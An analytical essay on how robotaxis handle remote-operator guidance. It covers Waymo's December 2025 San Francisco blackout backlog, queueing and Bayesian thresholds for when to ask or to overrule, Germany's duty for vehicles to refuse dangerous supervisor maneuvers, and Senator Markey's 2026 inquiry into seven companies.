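*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a robot given input it can't explain could stop and ask what the person meant, discard the input and carry on, or give it less weight in planning. The paper also describes a limit that matters for remote operators. Sometimes a person means something outside the robot's model, but the robot can still explain the input fairly well and mistakes the mismatch for ordinary human sloppiness. This happens more often with richer models, because they can explain almost anything. Following Milli and colleagues' advice to add more features therefore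 makes the robot overrule people less often, but also makes it harder to tell when the robot has misunderstood them.

One-word answers are the hardest to check. If the vehicle asks whether there is a school bus, a wrong "no" looks the same as a correct one. A drawn path contains more information. If an operator draws a wide curve around a piece of road where the ADS has detected nothing, the operator may have noticed a hole or a hanging cable.

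### When overruling the operator backfires

Suppose a worker on the sidewalk is signaling traffic to stop because a crane is about to swing a load over the street. The ADS can recognize people but not hand signals. It has asked the operator about a parked truck, and the operator tells it to stay put. The vehicle's sensors detect an empty lane and a green light. If the ADS discards the instruction because it conflicts with the sensor data, the vehicle drives under the load.

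This can easily happen. Suppose the ADS estimates only a 0.1 percent chance that something unseen makes the lane unsafe. With the same operator accuracy as before, the instruction to stay put raises that estimate to about 3 percent, which means the operator is still almost certainly wrong by the software's estimate. The vehicle stays put anyway, because 3 percent is far above the threshold set by the cost ratio of 1,000.

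This protection fails if the ADS doesn't allow for the possibility at all. The possibility then has a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio, so repeating the instruction has no effect. Designers should therefore reserve a small probability for dangers that the software has no category for.

Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, robots should err on the side of obedience. On the road, this is good advice only when the operator says to wait. In Austin, the mistake was following the operator. A vehicle should obey an instruction to wait even if it can't identify a reason for it, but should ask again if it can't identify a reason for an instruction to go.

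A vehicle with such a rule will wait more often and send more requests. That works as long as someone answers.

### The evening the traffic lights went out

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new and small.

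Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, reporting that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they had no notable problems with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and replies slowed down. Vehicles wait for an answer after sending a request, so some stood still at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the vehicles or return them to the depot. It had already begun returning some at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

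Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle could not proceed without outside help. Over 96 percent ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and staff or first responders had to fetch the rest. The count includes vehicles stuck in ordinary traffic as well as those stopped at dark signals. Waymo noted that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be sure that the vehicle needed the operator's help. A summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure is for stops, which averaged almost two per vehicle.

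Three weeks before these numbers became public, Waymo's representative refused to give them to the commission, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo still hasn't published how many requests its operators received or how long the vehicles waited for replies.

Waymo also hasn't fully explained why the trouble began at 5 p.m., hours after the first signals had failed. Chinmay Jain, who is in charge of driving behavior at the company, told a city hearing that the vehicles made more checks as they met more dark signals toward evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Nightfall may have contributed by making many vehicles less certain within the same half hour. In late December the sun sets in San Francisco shortly before 5 p.m., and an unlit traffic light is harder to see against a dark street.

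The delays also affected people who weren't using Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a city transit vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the surge in requests for the slow hotline too, so vehicles asking for confirmation also made it harder to report the vehicles that were blocking traffic.

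Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is a fair description of the backlog, but the software also made vehicles wait for an answer however long it took, which is reasonable only if answers come quickly.

Soon after the outage, Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the local mobile network might have failed, or that the vehicles might have rejected everything the operators suggested. Smith also suggested that companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo's later account, which points to the backlog, fits this last explanation better.

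### What 70 operators can handle

An example with invented rates shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose 70 operators are on duty, about as many as Waymo reported two months later, and each request takes 45 seconds. They can answer 70 × 60 ÷ 45, or about 93 requests a minute. If 90 requests arrive each minute, the operators can just about keep up, although a random burst will still make some vehicles wait. If 100 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by almost seven requests a minute.

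If the company requires two answers for every request, as a guard against mistakes, the same operators can handle only about 47 a minute.

| At 100 requests a minute | One answer each | Two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled per minute | 93 | 47 |
| Vehicles waiting after 10 minutes | About 67 | About 530 |
| Wait for the next vehicle to join the queue | About 45 seconds | More than 11 minutes |

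The company would need 150 operators to keep up with two answers per request. A real queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting vehicle doesn't send another request, but by then most vehicles in the area would be standing still.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If each request got one answer, 400 vehicles would be waiting after an hour at 100 requests a minute. If requests then fell to 80 a minute, the operators would need another half hour to catch up. In San Francisco, most incident reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

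The example is only an illustration, and Waymo's published figures suggest that the bottleneck that evening was elsewhere. Even if half of that day's roughly 7,000 crossings at dark signals had happened within one hour and every one had needed a confirmation, the vehicles would have sent fewer than 60 requests a minute, and 70 operators could have handled those at 45 seconds each. Perhaps only some of the operators were certified for this type of request, or answers took much longer than usual, or vehicles sent several requests at the same intersection. With 20 operators taking three minutes per request, for example, Waymo could have handled fewer than seven a minute. Waymo could easily determine the cause from its logs, and it matters because hiring more operators wouldn't help much if the vehicles were sending the same request repeatedly.

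Missy Cummings wants companies to have backup remote operators for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff would shorten the queue, but they would have to be trained and close to a workstation when the power fails, and they would have little to do on most days. Backups who are new or out of practice would probably make more mistakes than regular operators.

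The order of the queue is easier to change. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five are standing in a row, answering the one in front may free them all, while answering the third does nothing. A vehicle blocking an ambulance should come before one at the curb. The system should also delete a request once the vehicle has solved the problem itself. Waymo told the city in March that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems, but it didn't say when it would have enough capacity to guarantee faster responses.

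### Which questions are worth sending

The best way to shorten a queue is to send a request only when the answer could change what the vehicle does. At the school bus, with a 70 percent probability of active signals, a single operator's answer can't. The vehicle should wait even after a "no", because the probability that the signals are active is then 6.7 percent, which is still too high. The request takes up an operator's time, and a badly designed ADS might act on the "no" and proceed.

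With the same accuracy and cost ratio as before, the number of independent "no" answers the vehicle needs before it can pass depends on how likely the signals were to be active before it asked.

| Vehicle's own probability of active signals | "No"s needed before it may pass |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | None, so it need not ask |
| 0.1% to 3% | One |
| 3% to 51% | Two |
| 51% to 97% | Three |

A single answer is most useful in the second row. At 2 percent, the vehicle can't pass on its own judgment, but an operator's answer will let it pass about 95 percent of the time. At 70 percent, it makes more sense for the vehicle to watch the bus for another half minute and ask only if the evidence changes or the bus seems to have broken down. The real limits would be stricter than these because operators' mistakes are correlated in practice.

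Dark traffic lights are different, because the vehicle can follow the rule for a four-way stop without help. The confirmation mainly protects against a light that is on but that the ADS can't see, as may have happened at the red light in San Francisco in 2024. Whether that protection is worth the delay depends on how often operators refuse to confirm, which Waymo hasn't published. If they say "go" 9,999 times out of 10,000, the checks do little good and may train operators to click without looking. If they refuse once in 50 times, the checks could be preventing serious crashes.

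The requests that evening also had a common cause, so having operators answer them one at a time was wasteful. Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in questions about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. In terms of Bayes' rule, the mark raises the odds of an outage even before an operator answers. Suppose the ADS assigns a 90 percent probability to a light being out rather than hidden by glare. If the mark multiplies those odds by 50, the probability rises to 99.8 percent, and fewer vehicles need to ask.

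A whole fleet shares a mark like this, so it can also spread a mistake, as a wrong lane label could. Power returns block by block, so a vehicle that still has the mark could come to a light that is working again and red but hidden behind a truck, treat it as dead, and drive into cross traffic that has a green light. The ADS should use the mark only to interpret a signal that it can see is dark. The mark should also expire at each intersection as soon as any vehicle detects a working light there.

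The asking threshold can reasonably depend on the length of the queue. When replies take ten minutes, a vehicle that is 99 percent sure about a four-way stop may do less harm by proceeding carefully than by blocking the intersection. A long queue shouldn't make the acceptance threshold more lenient, because passing a school bus is just as dangerous when operators are busy. Waiting may do more harm if the vehicle is in the way, but then it should first look for a place where waiting does little harm. A vehicle that expects trouble at the next intersection can send its request a block early and pull over if nobody has replied by the time it gets there.

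## What laws and regulators require of the vehicle and the operator

In the United States, companies largely decide when their vehicles should follow a remote operator's guidance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concluded in March 2026 that no federal standards governed remote assistance. German law requires that if a remote operator sets a maneuver that would endanger people, the vehicle must reject it and bring itself to a safe stop.

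### Germany's duty to check

The rule dates from 2021, when Germany passed what the Library of Congress (2021) calls the Autonomous Driving Act. It allows vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas. The justice ministry's edition of the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), has the current wording, with amendments up to May 2026.

The act calls the remote operator a "technical supervisor", who must be a person rather than a company. In a memorandum to the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, the government explained that a company's internal organization could otherwise interfere with the supervisor's duties. The supervisor doesn't have to watch a vehicle constantly and may be responsible for several.

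Section 1e describes how the vehicle and the supervisor work together:

1. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it enters a minimal risk condition. It stops in the safest place it can and turns on its hazard lights.
2. The vehicle suggests maneuvers to the supervisor and sends data about the situation.
3. The supervisor decides whether to release a suggested maneuver. If the vehicle is stuck for another reason, the supervisor may also set a maneuver.
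4. The vehicle checks any maneuver that the supervisor has set. If it would endanger road users or bystanders, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition.

The German act also requires the vehicle to have a stable, protected radio connection and to enter a minimal risk condition if the connection breaks or an intruder gains access. Several American companies told Markey that their vehicles also stop when they lose the connection. His office took this as a sign that the vehicles depend on their operators. That may be true, but stopping is also a sensible precaution that German law requires.

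### Would the duty have caught a false "green"?

In San Francisco in 2024, a Waymo car moved off at a red light after a wrong command from a remote operator, and a moped rider braked and fell. Whether the German duty would have applied depends partly on what the operator sent, because section 1e covers a "maneuver" that the supervisor sets. If the operator only answered that the light was green and the car then planned the crossing itself, the manufacturer could argue that, under that wording, nobody had set a maneuver. A court might well reject this, since the answer has the same effect as a command to go.

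Even if the duty applied, the car would have to refuse only if the maneuver endangered people, and a red light alone doesn't prove that. The government's memorandum gives driving through a red light as an example of a maneuver that a supervisor might release, if a fault has left the light stuck on red. An operator who wrongly thought a light was stuck would therefore be making a decision that the law provides for, and the car couldn't refuse simply because it had detected red.

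The car would have to look for people at risk instead. "Endanger" is broader than "hit", so a moped rider who has to brake hard on a wet road should count. But the car needs to detect the rider before it sets off. A moped at 25 mph covers about 185 feet in the five seconds the car might take to clear the intersection. If a parked truck blocks the view beyond 60 feet, the car may find nobody in danger, start, and brake only when the moped appears, with much the same result as in San Francisco.

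Section 1e might also help by requiring the vehicle to recognize the limits of its system and enter a minimal risk condition when it reaches one. A car that can't see far enough to judge a crossing has arguably reached such a limit. But the government deliberately left the term undefined because vehicles differ in what they can do, so manufacturers have some freedom to decide where the limit lies.

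The check would be much stronger if the act were worded to allow a maneuver only when the vehicle has good evidence that it won't endanger anyone. A blocked view would then be a reason to wait. The car in Austin would also have had to stay where it was, since a student could have stepped out from behind the school bus. However, more vehicles would get stuck, including some at lights that really are broken.

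### Who may release a maneuver

The supervisor must also check the maneuver, and may release it only if the vehicle's data allow them to assess the situation and the maneuver doesn't endanger traffic safety. A supervisor with a blurred picture of a traffic light must therefore not release the vehicle, even if the screen has no "unsure" button. But the supervisor's check relies on data from the vehicle, so a dirty lens could cause both that check and the vehicle's own to fail.

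The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance on the approval and operation of autonomous vehicles, sets the detailed rules for supervisors. A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, electrical or aerospace engineering, training from the manufacturer, and a driver's license for the type of vehicle.

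The supervisor may delegate work to assistants, who need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade but apparently no engineering qualification. Assistants with a suitable license may release maneuvers, so the person approving a maneuver may not be an engineer. This probably matters little, because recognizing a red light doesn't require an engineering degree. The assistants' yearly training seems more relevant to the job, and it ends with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions.

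Under the German rule, before a supervisor can end a minimal risk condition, they must investigate what caused it and whether it was necessary, and document the result. In Chandler, such a rule might have kept the van from driving off repeatedly before anyone understood the problem. But these investigations would take a lot of time during a large disruption. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the San Francisco power outage. If the rule had applied to all of them and each investigation had taken five minutes, staff would have needed over 130 hours.

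The ordinance has an exception for this kind of emergency. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the owner's staff must get it off the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterward using the stored data. The rule may not cover a car that pauses briefly to send a question without turning on its hazard lights, because that car may not be in a minimal risk condition as the act defines it.

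German law also avoids some of the American dispute over who counts as the driver. According to the memorandum, the vehicle has no driver while it drives itself, but an owner who delegates supervision is generally responsible for the supervisor's fault.

### A record of every intervention

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle's owner to store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, even if nothing goes wrong, as well as after accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. If an operator sent a vehicle through a red light at an empty intersection, the intervention would be on record. American crash data would almost certainly miss it.

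The data include the number and times of released maneuvers, the network delay, and the commands and information that the vehicle received from outside. The act doesn't list the vehicle's question or the picture on the operator's screen. Without a record of them, an investigator could tell when the operator sent "go", but not whether the operator could see the light.

The Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves the vehicles, can demand the data along with the supervisor's name and qualifications. It may share nonpersonal data with universities for accident research. Under certain conditions, people who need the data for a legal claim after an accident can request them from the owner.

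The authority can also require manufacturers to give it access to their software and algorithms, which lets it check whether a vehicle refuses dangerous maneuvers. In 2021, the government expected that the authority would at first be unable to test some technical requirements, and planned to accept the manufacturer's own declaration during a transition period. Under the 2022 ordinance, manufacturers must submit a catalog of test scenarios with their application. If the catalog includes wrong commands from a supervisor, the authority can see how the vehicle responds before it reaches the road.

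### Rules beyond the German check

The German government based its approach partly on a 2018 resolution by a United Nations forum on road safety. It interpreted the resolution to mean that international treaties allow driverless vehicles if a person, either inside the vehicle or at any distance from it, can deactivate the automated driving. This helps when an operator notices a mistake by the vehicle, but it doesn't protect against the operator's own mistakes.

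A vehicle can also qualify for German roads with a type approval under a 2022 European Union regulation. The Road Traffic Act lists this approval in addition to its own technical requirements, so, as the act is worded, an EU-approved vehicle still has to check its supervisor's maneuvers.

The California rules the companies mention apply to the remote operator. Zoox told Markey that it trains its remote operators to meet the requirements of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Nuro wrote that the department reviews its California-based operators and adds them to the company's permits. Training and vetting can make wrong answers less frequent, but they don't change how the vehicle responds to one.

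The US regulator NHTSA has set conditions for remote assistance in at least one case. Its exemption for Zoox's vehicles expressly permits remote guidance and requires training and reporting. NHTSA can therefore regulate remote operators when a company needs its permission, but the conditions it set for Zoox don't bind Zoox's competitors.

Germany has drafted separate rules for remote driving. The draft ordinance of November 2024 (European Commission, 2024) covers vehicles that a person steers from outside with technical equipment, and it leaves the sections on autonomous driving unchanged. The separation makes sense because a vehicle can check a planned maneuver before it moves but can't check a remote driver's next turn of the wheel in advance.

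### What seven companies told a senator

Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies on February 3, 2026, and published his report on March 31. His office found that every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and that none disclosed how often its operators intervene.

The companies make different promises about unsafe guidance from remote operators. Nuro says its system is designed to override any input that could create a safety risk. Zoox promises that its robotaxis won't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but a robotaxi can check guidance only against its sensor data and maps. Waymo says in its letter that its automated driving system is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, which doesn't clearly cover a remote operator's one-word answer to a question about a school bus.

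Tesla does not promise in its letter to ignore dangerous advice. A command can stay within every limit and pass every check the letter describes and still steer the car into a fence. Tesla may have told Markey's office more in private, but its published letter doesn't support the claim that all seven companies made the same promise.

Markey also asked for every crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed.

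| Company | Where the operators work | Answer about incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Listed none, and repeated that its operators only advise |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Referred to NHTSA's crash data and claimed confidentiality |
| Motional | Nevada | No crash or near miss |
| Nuro | United States | No direct answer, but no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million autonomous miles |
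| Tesla | Texas and California | Skipped the question |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Claimed confidentiality |
| Zoox | United States | Referred to its crash reports |

Only Motional clearly denied that its remote operators' advice had ever contributed to an incident. Markey's office notes that Motional typically operates with a person on board to supervise, so its clean record is weaker evidence about vehicles without a supervisor. Interiano explained that Aurora's operators can't drive the trucks, which doesn't answer Markey's question about whether their advice had ever contributed to an incident. Nuro's figure doesn't fully answer it either, since an incident can involve wrong advice without the company being at fault.

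### Would a US driver's license have helped?

Markey's office objects that Waymo uses operators in the Philippines and requires them to hold only a Philippine license. The office argues that a foreign license doesn't prove that someone knows American traffic rules. Waymo replies that it trains all its operators on local rules and tests them on each type of request. Every other company employs operators in the United States with US licenses, though Motional exempts a few people who can't get a license because of a disability.

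The Austin case doesn't support the objection to overseas staff, because the operator who wrongly answered "No" was in Novi, Michigan, according to the NTSB. Markey's office cites the case and asks whether the operator had a US license, but the case shows that an operator in the United States can make the kind of mistake that worries Markey. One case can't show whether operators in the Philippines make more or fewer mistakes than those in the United States. Waymo could check by comparing the error rates at its centers.

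After publishing his report, Markey asked NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, to investigate how the industry uses remote operators. He also announced a bill that would set standards for operators' location, latency and qualifications and impose reporting requirements, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

The bill, as announced, would regulate the remote operator and the operator's link to the vehicle. The announcement doesn't mention a duty for the vehicle to check the operator's guidance, even though the report's last finding is that a vehicle followed dangerous guidance. Markey could close this gap by borrowing from the German act, preferably with the stricter wording that requires the vehicle to wait until it has evidence that nobody is in danger.

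### The companies' case for keeping the numbers private

The companies give reasons for not publishing how often their operators intervene. Waymo says the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the ADS resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. It also says requests per mile have fallen over time. May Mobility argues that companies count in different ways, so a comparison could mislead the public. Both say competitors could exploit the figures.

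Waymo's first argument is fair but limited, because Markey also asked what share of sessions ended with human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure excludes requests that the ADS resolves by itself. May Mobility's objection is a reason to adopt a common definition. Germany already has a usable starting point, since it requires owners to record how many maneuvers their supervisors release and when.

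The worry about competitors is a stronger objection, but it doesn't justify keeping the figures from regulators. Waymo told Markey that, without legal protection, it couldn't put them in a letter he might publish. Aurora offered a confidential briefing, and Tesla was willing to discuss other ways of addressing his concerns. If NHTSA collected the data confidentially and published industry totals, it could protect individual companies' figures and still show whether wrong guidance is common.

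Companies can publish useful data on remote assistance without revealing everything, as Motional has done. It wrote that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent now. The figures show that the software has improved at one kind of problem, but not how often the vehicles need help.

The letters also describe practices that Markey's report mostly leaves out. When May Mobility finds a session that an operator could have handled better, it counsels the operator and recreates the event in a simulator for training. Aurora investigates how a mistake occurred and may change the tools as a result. Tesla's team leads review randomly chosen requests and take an operator off duty for coaching if they find a knowledge gap.

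Even so, the letters support Markey's complaint that safety practices vary widely. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, while most of May Mobility's work less than eight hours and get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo tests 45 percent of its operators for drugs and alcohol every three months. Aurora screens applicants, and the only later tests it mentions are for operators whom a manager has reason to suspect of drug or alcohol use. Without error rates, nobody outside the companies can tell which practices work best to keep operators alert.

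Motional says that path plans reviewed by its operators can become "high-confidence training data", and that it uses them to share lessons across the fleet. If an operator approves a bad path and nobody notices, the software might learn the mistake and repeat it. A regulator that requires companies to log wrong guidance should also require them to remove it from their training data.

### The industry's best practice and the Waymo audit

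The main industry guideline is the 2023 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. Interiano wrote that Aurora "led the charge" to create the guideline's definitions because the company wanted a clear distinction between remote assistance and remote control. The guideline also covers operator training and how to respond to an event that triggers a request.

Aurora says it conforms to the best practice. TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program against the same best practice in 2025. The auditors spent several days watching training and daily work at a remote assistance center, and they also looked at cybersecurity. Waymo says the audit confirmed that its policies and practices follow the best practice, and it believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

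The outside audit is more convincing than Waymo's description of itself, particularly because the auditors watched people at work. Waymo described the audit in its letter, but Markey's report doesn't discuss it. However, the consortium wrote the standard that the auditors used, and Aurora, which has its own remote operators, played a leading part. Following the standard also doesn't show how often operators are wrong. Even if the auditors found that Waymo's staff only advise the cars and don't steer them, a car can still follow bad advice.

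In January 2026, after the audit, the operator in Novi gave the wrong answer about the school bus. No audit can rule out every mistake, so this one alone doesn't discredit the audit. The federal investigation could provide a better test of what the auditors approved. Investigators can check whether the operator held the right certificate for this type of question and, if so, whether the training for it included a bus with flashing lights and other cars driving past.
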